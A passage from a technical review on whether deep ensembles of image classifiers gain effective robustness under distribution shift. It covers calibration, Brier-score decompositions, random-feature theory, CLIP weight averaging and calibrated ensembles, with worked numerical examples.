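The deep ensemble is clearly better calibrated than the single network at severity 5. Their ECEs differ by 0.117, far more than the 95% margins of 0.009 and 0.014. But the ensemble's ECE of 0.206 is still poor, and 29 times its ECE on clean images. Its excellent calibration on clean images was therefore a poor guide to its calibration on heavily corrupted ones.

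As the shift increases, the ensemble's calibration advantage grows in absolute terms but shrinks in relative terms. Its ECE is 0.027 (79%) lower than the single network's on clean images and 0.117 (36%) lower at severity 5.

Most of the ECE gap between the single network and the ensemble at severity 5 comes from the ensemble's lower confidence. If the networks are overconfident in nearly every bin, which is likely at this severity, mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE. That gives about 88% for the single network and 78% for the ensemble, although the ensemble is only 1.7 points more accurate. Confidence accounts for about 0.100 of the 0.117 difference in ECE, and accuracy for the rest. MC-dropout is about as accurate as the deep ensemble at severity 5 but has a higher ECE, so accuracy can't explain that difference either.

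BatchEnsemble did little better than the single network. Zamyatin and colleagues found that its members made almost identical predictions, so averaging them hardly changed the confidence. They caution that the method's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

These results are good evidence that a deep ensemble can be better calibrated than a network of the same design, but they don't establish effective robustness. The ensemble was also more accurate and better calibrated on clean images, and the comparison didn't include a larger single network to match it or a temperature-scaled single network.

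### Comparisons with temperature-scaled networks

Temperature scaling is an important control because so much of the difference comes from confidence, and it takes much less compute than training several networks. In the 2019 benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, it closed about 60% of the gap in upper-quartile ECE between a single network and the ensemble. Rescaling a single network can therefore reproduce much of the ensemble's advantage under heavy corruption, though not all of it when the temperature is fitted on clean data.

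Some evidence also comes from natural shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms from new scanners and camera-trap images from new places. Ensembles made from random combinations of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members with each of several calibration methods, including temperature scaling.

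Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than scaling the finished ensemble, but higher ECE in distribution on five of the eight tasks. We would expect this if averaging well-calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident. Scaling after averaging tests robustness more fairly, because it corrects the ensemble's in-distribution confidence as it does for a single network. Ensembles scaled this way still did better than their members, so a general drop in confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

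Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten in-distribution images. This made single networks better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, though sometimes worse calibrated in distribution. It often made ensembles worse calibrated. An ensemble that is better calibrated than an ordinary temperature-scaled network may therefore not be better calibrated than the best-calibrated single network.

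Temperature scaling is also a weak baseline for some newer networks. If a network is underconfident in distribution, scaling raises its confidence, which can make it overconfident under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary ImageNet images from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 of ImageNet-C and by 0.034 at severity 5. At those severities, an ensemble with lower ECE than scaled EVA might not have lower ECE than unscaled EVA.

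None of these comparisons with temperature-scaled networks used a single model as accurate as the ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues compared each ensemble with the average of its members, which were less accurate, and most of their ensembles mixed architectures. More accurate models tend to have lower ECE under shift, so a larger network with temperature scaling might do as well as the ensemble. A direct test would match the two on in-distribution accuracy, fit a temperature to each on the same clean images, and compare their calibration under shift.

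## Why averaging similar networks should stay on the trend

Ensembles follow the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score, even though their members disagree more on shifted data and averaging helps most where they disagree. This is because the trend usually predicts that any model that is better in distribution will gain even more under shift. An ensemble beats the trend only if its members' disagreement grows by more than the predicted gain does. Measurements and simple mathematical models both suggest that it usually doesn't.

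### What disagreement is worth

The Brier score shows this most clearly, because the benefit of averaging has an exact formula. For one test example, let $t_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Each member's error on class $k$ splits into two parts:

$$p_k^{(m)} - t_k = \left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right) + \left(\bar p_k - t_k\right)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Summing over classes gives

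$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\left(p_k^{(m)} - t_k\right)^2}_{\text{members' mean Brier score}} - \underbrace{\sum_k\left(\bar p_k - t_k\right)^2}_{\text{ensemble's Brier score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right)^2}_{\text{variance of the predictions}}$$

Abe and colleagues print this equation with the sign reversed in their main text, which would mean averaging makes the score worse. The last line of the derivation in their appendix has the right sign.

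Here is a check with two members and two classes:

| | Brier score if class 1 is true | Brier score if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Member 2, probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the members | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Ensemble, probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Every probability is 0.2 away from its mean, so the variance is 0.04 per class and 0.08 in total, which matches the gain. This gain is the same whichever class is true. Averaging also never makes the NLL worse than the members' mean NLL, but the NLL gain depends on the true class. It is 0.04 if class 1 is true and 0.29 if class 2 is.

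Accuracy has no such guarantee. In a two-class problem, if two members give the true class a probability of 0.51 and a third gives it 0.10, two of the three are right, but the ensemble's average is 0.37, so its prediction is wrong.

### How much disagreement would have to grow

Suppose that single models follow a straight Brier trend with slope $s$ and that the members lie on it, with mean scores $B$ in distribution and $B'$ under shift. Let $V$ and $V'$ be the average variance of their predictions on the two test sets. The ensemble scores $B - V$ in distribution, so the trend predicts a shifted score of $B' - sV$. Its actual score is $B' - V'$. The ensemble therefore beats the prediction by

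$$V' - sV$$

For example, suppose the slope is 2 and the members score 0.12 in distribution and 0.30 under shift, with an in-distribution variance of 0.02. The ensemble scores 0.10 in distribution, and the trend predicts 0.26 under shift. If the variance doubles to 0.04 under shift, the ensemble scores 0.26 and has no effective robustness. If the variance rises by half, to 0.03, the ensemble scores 0.27, which is worse than predicted. The ensemble does better than the trend only if the variance more than doubles.

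So the greater disagreement that Fort and colleagues found on corrupted images doesn't imply effective robustness. To see whether it only reflects harder images, Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain. They measured a model's uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty is the members' mean uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. In the two-member example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34, and the ensemble's is 0.42. The difference is again 0.08.

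They used ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each with five members. Variance was generally higher on the shifted images. They then fitted a curve that gives the expected variance at each level of the members' average uncertainty, once for in-distribution images and once for shifted ones. The two curves were nearly identical. For WideResNets on CINIC-10 and AlexNets on ImageNet-V2, the area under the curve changed by about 1%. The results were similar when they measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Fort and colleagues had.

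Members therefore disagree more under shift mainly because each member is uncertain about more of the images. There were a few exceptions under synthetic corruptions. For example, on CIFAR-10-C with the strongest Gaussian noise, an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks was clearly more diverse than its members' uncertainty would suggest. These exceptions weren't consistent across networks or corruptions.

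This test weakens the usual explanation for why ensembles should be special, which is that disagreement between members responds to unfamiliar data in a way that a single network's uncertainty does not. The test doesn't measure $V' - sV$ directly, so the direct evidence is still the plot of in-distribution Brier scores against shifted ones.

For contrast, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model that can compute its uncertainty exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its variance was much higher in the unfamiliar range, even at equal levels of noise. The comparison is a little unfair to ensembles, though, because a network's uncertainty depends on how familiar an input is, so holding it fixed removes some of the effect of the shift. The noise in the Gaussian process doesn't depend on familiarity, so holding it fixed doesn't have this effect.

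### Do ensembles and larger networks improve on the same images?

If ensembling does much the same thing as enlarging a network, both should help on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4 each improved the Brier score over one ResNet-18. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

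These correlations arise partly because both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18. When it does unusually badly on an image, both gains tend to be larger. Even if the three models' scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the gains would have a correlation of 0.5.

The control comparisons are therefore more informative, because they share the same starting point. Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a second large network, and then the large network with a second ensemble. Neither change made a statistically significant difference to the pattern of gains, for either Brier score or NLL. The same was true of a VGG-11 ensemble on CINIC-10. The gains are clearly similar, but the test uses a conservative threshold and could have missed modest differences. On CIFAR-10.1, the test statistic would have had to exceed 0.15, and the largest value was 0.008.

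### Linear classifiers

Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model explains why an average might stay on the trend for accuracy too. Their theorem puts a linear classifier close to one probit line as long as its weights are independent of the direction of the shift. An average of linear classifiers is also a linear classifier:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m^\top x = \bar\theta^\top x, \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

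The members' weights depend only on the training data and on random choices made during training, so $\bar\theta$ also depends only on these. The theorem therefore applies to the ensemble, with the same line and the same margin of error.

Averaging can still help a lot. Suppose each member's weights have a useful part, which points along the line between the two class centres, and a random part that is $\sqrt{3}$ times as long and perpendicular to it. If the members' random parts are also perpendicular to each other, averaging four members keeps the useful part and halves the length of the random part. If each class centre is $3\sigma$ from the origin, in-distribution accuracy rises from 93.3% to 98.8%. If the probit line has a slope of 0.7, accuracy under shift rises from 85.3% to 94.4%. The gain is larger under shift, but any linear classifier with 98.8% in-distribution accuracy would also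 score about 94.4% under shift.

This argument applies to averages of the classifiers' raw scores, but deep ensembles average probabilities. With two members and the usual logistic function, both methods give the same predicted class, but with three they can differ. For example, raw scores of 3, −1 and −1 have a positive mean, which favours class 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.953, 0.269 and 0.269, and their mean is just under 0.5, which favours the other class. An ensemble that averages probabilities is therefore not exactly linear, so the theorem applies to it only approximately.

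#### A proposition about distance from the trend

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same Gaussian model to argue that ensembles are better than single networks. For a classifier $g$, they define

$$G(g) = \left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}(g)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D}(g))\right|$$

Their Proposition 1 states that an ensemble's $G$ is at most the average $G$ of its members. They describe this as a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

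But $G$ is the absolute distance from the trend line on the probit scale, not the drop in accuracy, so it is the same for a model above the line as for one equally far below it. If all the members were above the line, the proposition would limit how far above it the ensemble could be. If the proposition were true in general, it would be a reason to expect little effective robustness from ensembles.

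The proposition also needs two assumptions that appear only in the proof: the members' weights have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction. Such members make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them has little effect. Without the second assumption, the inequality can fail. Suppose two members have perpendicular weights of equal length, and the shift points exactly halfway between them. $G$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift. That cosine is 0.71 for each member but 1 for their average, so the ensemble is farther from the trend than its members.

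In Miller and colleagues' version of the model, every shift direction is equally likely. Any fixed set of weights then has the same expected distance from the trend line, so averaging the members does not change that expected distance.

Fang and colleagues studied a different problem, detecting images that belong to none of the known classes. For one detection method with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Single networks wrongly accepted 24.7% of house-number images on average, while ensembles of eight accepted only 3.8%. The standard deviation also fell from 12.7 points to 0.5. Some of that drop was inevitable because they drew every ensemble from the same ten networks, so any two shared at least six members. The average still improved greatly, but this compares ensembles with their own members, so it doesn't show effective robustness.

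### Ensembles of very wide models

Linear classifiers are far simpler than deep networks. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a model that is closer to a neural network but still allows proofs. In random-feature regression, the first layer computes $D$ features of the input with random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the last layer:

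$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the random weight vector of feature $i$, $\phi$ computes the feature and $\theta_i$ is its trained weight. The model is overparameterized, meaning it has more features than the $N$ training examples and can fit every example exactly. Many choices of $\theta$ achieve this, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Ensemble members share the training data and differ only in their random features.

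As $D$ grows, the predictions of a single model approach those of an infinitely wide one. According to Theorem 3.2, the average of infinitely many finite-width models gives exactly the same predictions as the infinitely wide model at every input. If that is right, the predictions also match under any dataset shift. This implies that ensembles lie wherever a very wide single model does, though it doesn't prove that they lie on the baseline trend. Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that single models of many sizes follow that trend.

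The proof splits each feature's value at a test input into a part that is predictable from its values at the training inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. The predictable part produces the infinitely wide model's prediction. The remainder adds an error, which averages to zero if the remainder has mean zero and is independent of the training values, as earlier work with Gaussian features assumed. Dern and colleagues claim that the error also averages to zero in the more realistic case where the remainder depends on the training values, but that claim can be false.

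A small example shows this. Suppose there is one training example, with answer 1, and each member has two features. Each feature has a random weight $\omega$ that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Its value is $\omega$ at the training input and $\omega^3$ at the test input. The smallest-norm solution predicts

$$h = \frac{\omega_1^4 + \omega_2^4}{\omega_1^2 + \omega_2^2}$$

Each member's prediction is 1 if both weights are 1, 3.4 if they differ and 4 if both are 2, so the infinite ensemble predicts 2.95. The infinitely wide model predicts the mean of $\omega^4$ divided by the mean of $\omega^2$, which is $8.5/2.5 = 3.4$. The two predictions are therefore not exactly equal in general, but the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$, and with 200 features per member the ensemble would predict about 3.397. The theorem still holds approximately for wide members, and in one of the paper's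 demonstrations the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable by eye from the infinitely wide one.

#### The same number of parameters

Real ensembles have only a few members, so it is fairer to compare an ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each to a single model with $MD$ features. If all of these models have the same expected prediction, the ensemble and the single model differ in expected squared error only through variance. Averaging $M$ independent members divides the variance by $M$, and multiplying the number of features by $M$ does roughly the same.

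With Gaussian features, a model's variance is exactly proportional to $1/(D-N-1)$, where $D$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of training examples. For 12 training examples, an ensemble of four members with 200 features each has variance proportional to $1/748$, and a single model with 800 features has variance proportional to $1/787$. The large model's variance is therefore slightly lower at every test input. Its advantage grows when the members have barely more features than training examples. With 20 features per member, the ensemble's variance is 2.4 times that of the corresponding large model.

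Dern and colleagues also compared small neural networks trained on 12,000 examples of California house prices. An ensemble had about the same error as a single larger network with the same total number of parameters. When the members had too few parameters to fit the training data, the ensemble's predictions differed much more from a large model's. This is expected in theory, because averaging small random-feature models acts like ridge regression, which shrinks the weights. The result supports Abe and colleagues' suspicion that their own findings depend on large members and may not apply to random forests.

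The equivalence is also only approximate when large members have a ridge penalty. By Theorem 3.5, an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times the strength of the penalty. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024), released at about the same time, covers the case where the penalty is tuned for the best results. According to Dern and colleagues, it too finds that ensembles have little advantage over larger single models, though under stronger assumptions about the features.

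#### What the members' variance measures

If members on average predict the same as an infinitely wide model, then the variance among members is the expected squared difference between a member and that wide model. Members therefore disagree most on inputs where a larger model would change the prediction. This fits the correlated gains that Abe and colleagues measured.

It also explains why disagreement can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity. With Gaussian features, the variance is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which depends on how well the training inputs determine the prediction at a new one. With ReLU features, which most image networks use, Dern and colleagues found that the two differed substantially across the range of inputs.

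### Where real networks differ from the theory

Random-feature models start training with the last layer at zero, but ordinary networks start from random values, and some of that randomness remains after training. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) shows this for linear models with more weights than training examples, where each ensemble member ends at the solution nearest its starting weights.

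Suppose the only training input is $(1, 0)$, with answer 1. A member that starts with weights $(0.2, 0.5)$ ends at $(1, 0.5)$, and one that starts at $(-0.3, -0.5)$ ends at $(1, -0.5)$. Both predict 1 on the training input, but at $(1, 2)$ they predict 2 and 0. Their average has weights $(1, 0)$ and predicts 1 there. A single model that starts at zero also ends at $(1, 0)$, so one model can replace the ensemble if it has the right starting point.

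Extra width alone doesn't have this effect. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses an earlier result about infinitely wide networks, in which the trained function is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\left(Y - f_0(X)\right)$$

Here $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and answers, and $\Theta$ measures how strongly training on one input changes the prediction at another. Training removes the influence of $f_0$ at the training inputs but not elsewhere. An ensemble averages out what remains, while a single infinitely wide network keeps it unless its initial output is zero. Removing this randomness improves predictions on new in-distribution inputs as well as shifted ones, so this advantage over widening doesn't put the ensemble above the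 trend.

In deep networks, averaging weights is also not equivalent to averaging outputs. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of networks on different parts of a dataset and tested networks whose weights lay between the two. For deep designs such as ResNet and VGG, the loss often rose between the two originals, and in some cases accuracy fell by up to 15% even though the loss rose only slightly. A network with the average weights can therefore be much worse than either original, while an ensemble that averages their outputs is usually better than both. The proof for linear classifiers doesn't carry over to such networks. Hepburn and colleagues also found simple networks whose weights were nearly perpendicular, contrary to an assumption in Fang and colleagues' proof.

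The Gaussian model also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, and this assumption may matter more in practice. It fails when the classifiers rely on spurious correlations. *Shifts* (2021), which describes a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, argues that ensembles should be robust in this case because each member relies on different spurious correlations, whose effects partly cancel in the average.

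How much averaging reduces reliance on a misleading feature depends on how different the members are. If three linear classifiers give the feature weights of 1, 0 and −1, the average weight is 0, but if the weights are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the average is still 1.0. Members of a homogeneous ensemble see the same examples and share many of their mistakes, so the second case seems more likely for a correlation that is strong in the training data. Members trained in different ways may rely on different features, and some may lie above the trend before averaging.

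## Ensembles of differently trained models, from 2022

Abe and colleagues tested heterogeneous ensembles that mixed architectures, but all the members were trained on the same dataset. The members lay on the trend, and so did the ensembles. An ensemble has a better chance of beating the trend if one of its members already does. Some models do because they were trained on more varied data, and others because of a training technique that discourages reliance on misleading features. Averaging such a model with an ordinary one is often more accurate than using either alone, both in distribution and under shift. But most of the effective robustness comes from the unusual member, and the average usually has less of it than that member alone.

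### Why CLIP lies above the ImageNet trend

The best-known model above the ImageNet trend is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task's own labelled images. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for a typical ImageNet model.

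Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its variety, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time, and the training objective of matching images with text. Size alone was an unlikely cause, because training on a random subset of the data doesn't move a model off the trend.

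To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They trained CLIP models on these images with the text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. The CLIP models roughly followed the ordinary ImageNet trend, so learning from captions hadn't made them robust. The researchers also tried the reverse on 15 million captioned images from another collection, training a network on the images alone and then turning the captions into class labels by searching them for class names. This method matched the accuracy of CLIP training without using a language model. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contribute little or nothing.

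The comparison on identical images is good evidence about the effect of captions at a small scale. But the most accurate CLIP model in the comparison of caption formats reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, while a large CLIP model reaches about 76%, so captions might matter more at a larger scale.

CLIP's effective robustness also means something slightly different from an ordinary model's. Ordinary models are trained on ImageNet, which probably raises their accuracy there more than on other datasets. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet isn't in-distribution data for it, and it may be above the trend partly because it hasn't specialized in that dataset.

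### Averaging a zero-shot model with a specialized one

Specializing CLIP for ImageNet reduces its robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained only the last layer on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 72.6%. The five sets were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

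They then combined the two models by averaging their weights. This is usually different from averaging outputs, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. When only the last layer differs, though, the two methods are identical:

$$\left((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\right)^\top g(x) = (1-\alpha)\,W_0^\top g(x) + \alpha\,W_1^\top g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output of the fixed image network, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the zero-shot and fine-tuned last layers, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the fine-tuned model. This ensemble averages raw class scores instead of probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging probabilities worked about equally well. They also averaged CLIP's outputs with those of two EfficientNets unrelated to CLIP.

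| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 6.1 | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned last layer | 85.2% | 75.8% | 9.4 | 72.6% |
| Zero-shot + fine-tuned, equal weights | 83.7% | 76.3% | 7.4 | 75.9% |
| Zero-shot + fine-tuned, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 85.3% | 76.9% | 8.4 | 74.8% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86.5% | 77.7% | 8.8 | 62.3% |
| CLIP + EfficientNet-B6, equal weights | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 75.9% |
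| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.8% | 7.5 | 71.5% |
| CLIP + EfficientNet-L2, equal weights | 87.4% | 80.6% | 6.8 | 78.8% |

Averaging gives more effective robustness than using the fine-tuned model alone. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the ensemble has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the fine-tuned model but is 2.2 points more accurate on the shifted sets. It is also more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

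On ImageNet-V2, each equal-weight ensemble has about the average effective robustness of its two members, so averaging does not seem to create robustness that neither member had. The ensemble's accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 lies between its members' drops and within 0.4 points of their midpoint. Differences in this drop are close to differences in effective robustness because ordinary models of very different accuracy have similar drops.

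Averaging looks better on the other shifts. Across all five shifts, the ensemble of CLIP and EfficientNet-B6 beats EfficientNet-B6 by 13.6 points and zero-shot CLIP by 2.5. But it beats CLIP by 9.6 points on ImageNet, so it would have more effective robustness than CLIP only if the trend predicted a gain of less than 2.5 points under shift from a gain that large on ImageNet. This seems unlikely, because the trend on ImageNet-V2 predicts nearly 10 points and the one on ImageNet-A is steep at these accuracies.

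The average works well partly because each model tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest class scores. This gap was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and larger for the zero-shot model under shift. When the two models' predictions differed on shifted images, the ensemble's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. By contrast, two last layers trained on the same data were so similar that averaging them had almost no benefit.

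### Calibrating the members first

If the more confident member decides each disagreement, an overconfident one will win too often. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, proposed a way to prevent this without any shifted data:

1. Take a standard model, trained in the ordinary way, and a robust model, trained with some technique that improves accuracy under shift but often costs accuracy in distribution.
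2. On held-out in-distribution data, choose a temperature for each model that makes its mean confidence equal its accuracy.
3. Average the two models' rescaled probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.

Several techniques produced the robust models. Some techniques left out inputs likely to mislead the model, such as the location of a satellite image. Others trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, or made a network's internal features similar across data sources. For ImageNet, the robust model was zero-shot CLIP.

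| Shift | Standard, in distribution | Robust, in distribution | Ensemble, in distribution | Standard, shifted | Robust, shifted | Ensemble, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of objects) | 93.6% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Landcover (satellite data from Africa) | 76.9% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
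| Cropland (new US states) | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 85.6% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| CelebA (faces with hats) | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| DomainNet and STL-10, mean | 91% | 91% | 94% | 69% | 86% | 87% |
| Three ImageNet shifts and camera traps, mean | 82% | 75% | 83% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| All eleven shifts, mean | 88.7% | 86.8% | 90.3% | 65.2% | 72.3% | 74.5% |

(The shifted figures in the two combined rows are partly worked out from the published overall means. In-distribution means count ImageNet once. The abstract of the conference version by Kumar and colleagues counts ten natural shifts, not eleven.)

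The ensemble was at least as accurate as its better member on ten of the eleven shifts. The exception was DomainNet, where models are trained on sketches and tested on photographs. There, the ensemble was slightly less accurate than the robust model.

These are large gains over the standard model, but the comparison with two robust models is less favourable. On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues also averaged pairs of the same type:

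| Pair | In distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

The mixed pair is 2.1 points better than the robust pair in distribution but only 0.3 points better under shift. Unless the baseline trends are nearly flat, they predict a bigger gain under shift, so the mixed pair probably has less effective robustness. But it recovers the in-distribution accuracy lost by using the robust technique, with almost no drop under shift. Kumar and colleagues didn't fit baseline trends, so the exact difference in effective robustness is unknown.

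#### An example where it works and one where it fails

Kumar and colleagues explain the method with a simple model. Let $s$ and $r$ be the outputs of the standard and robust models, and assume that they are independent once we know the true class $y$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid r, s) \propto \frac{P(y \mid r)\,P(y \mid s)}{P(y)}$$

If the classes are equally common and both models are calibrated, the best possible prediction is the class with the largest product of the two models' probabilities. Kumar and colleagues instead average the probabilities, which they found slightly more reliable under shift. The independence assumption is strong, since many of the same images are likely to be hard for both networks.

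In an invented example, two models classify photographs of cows and camels. The standard model uses the background, which is distinctive in 80% of in-distribution photographs. On those, its confidence is 0.95 and it is right 95% of the time. On the rest, its confidence is 0.6 and it is right 60% of the time. The robust model uses the animal's shape. Its confidence is always 0.8, and it is right 80% of the time.

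When the two models disagree, the average favours the more confident one. The ensemble therefore follows the standard model on distinctive backgrounds and the robust model on other backgrounds. It is right on $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%$ of the photographs.

| | In distribution | Background rarely distinctive | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88% | 67% | 12% |
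| Robust model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ensemble of calibrated models | 92% | 83% | 20% |
| Ensemble with an overconfident standard model | 88% | 67% | 12% |

In the second column, only 20% of the backgrounds are distinctive. The standard model is less confident on the rest, so the robust model determines the ensemble's predictions there, and the ensemble beats both members. The ensemble still loses 9 points under the shift, while the robust model loses none.

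In the third column, cows stand on sand and camels on grass. The standard model is as confident as before but is right only 5% of the time on distinctive backgrounds and 40% on the others. The ensemble still follows the standard model on distinctive backgrounds, so it does far worse than the robust model. Calibration on in-distribution data can't prevent this, because nothing in those data indicates that the association will reverse.

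The last row shows why calibration matters. If the standard model's raw scores are four times too large, even its lower confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.84. This is above the robust model's 0.8, so the ensemble always follows the standard model. Dividing the standard model's scores by a temperature of 4 restores its original confidences.

#### How well real models fit the example

The real results agree with both parts of the example. Across the eleven natural shifts and three artificial ones, calibrated ensembles had a mean accuracy of 74.7% under shift, compared with 73.1% for ensembles that used plain averaging. On DomainNet, calibration raised the ensemble's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. *Calibrated Ensembles*, an earlier workshop version with six datasets, also found that plain averaging was slightly less accurate under shift than the robust model, and that calibration removed this gap. Calibration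 had not helped in earlier studies of ensembles whose members differed mainly in random seed, probably because such members are miscalibrated in similar ways.

Choosing the ensemble's weights to maximize in-distribution accuracy worked worse than either, with 72.1% under shift. For ImageNet, weights chosen this way gave 82.7% in distribution but only 64.7% on ImageNet-R, where zero-shot CLIP alone scored 77.5%. Tuning on in-distribution data favors the standard model, which is specialized to that data, and doesn't measure how much accuracy this specialization loses elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues instead recommend equal weights when nothing is known about the shift. In their main tests, the best fixed weight beat equal weights by at most half a point on average over the five shifts.

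The three artificial shifts reverse a misleading association. In Waterbirds, most training images show water birds against water and land birds against land, and models are scored on the group of images where they do worst. The standard model scored 60.4% and the robust one 88.1%. The other two shifts use text. In one of them, words like "never" usually accompany a contradiction in the training data but not under shift. In all three cases, the ensemble's accuracy was between its members'. Averaging the published means across the three shifts gives about 75% for the ensemble, 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust ones. The ensemble was therefore about 8 points less accurate than the robust models alone.

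The explanation based on confidence doesn't fit every natural shift. Even after calibration on in-distribution data, the models were poorly calibrated under shift, with a mean ECE of 0.113 for the standard models and 0.068 for the robust ones. On Landcover, the robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard one under shift but 6 points less confident. The ensemble still did slightly better than both, so confidence on individual images must have been more informative than the averages show.

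### When members rely on different misleading features

So far, the effective robustness came mainly from one member that was already above the trend. Averaging members that all lie on the trend could, in principle, also produce effective robustness if each relies on a different spurious feature.

Suppose two models both use an animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other uses fur colour. Shape adds 1 to the score of the right class. The extra feature adds another 1 when helpful and subtracts 1.5 when misleading, and a model is right if the total is positive. Each model is wrong whenever its extra feature is misleading. The average of the two is wrong only when both extra features are misleading, because if just one is, the mean score is 0.75.

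If each feature misleads on 5% of in-distribution images and 30% of shifted ones, independently of the other, each model scores 95% in distribution and 70% under shift. The ensemble scores 99.75% and 91%. A probit line with a slope of 0.7 through the members' results also predicts 91% under shift for a model with 99.75% in-distribution accuracy, so the ensemble's effective robustness would be about zero despite its 21-point gain on shifted images.

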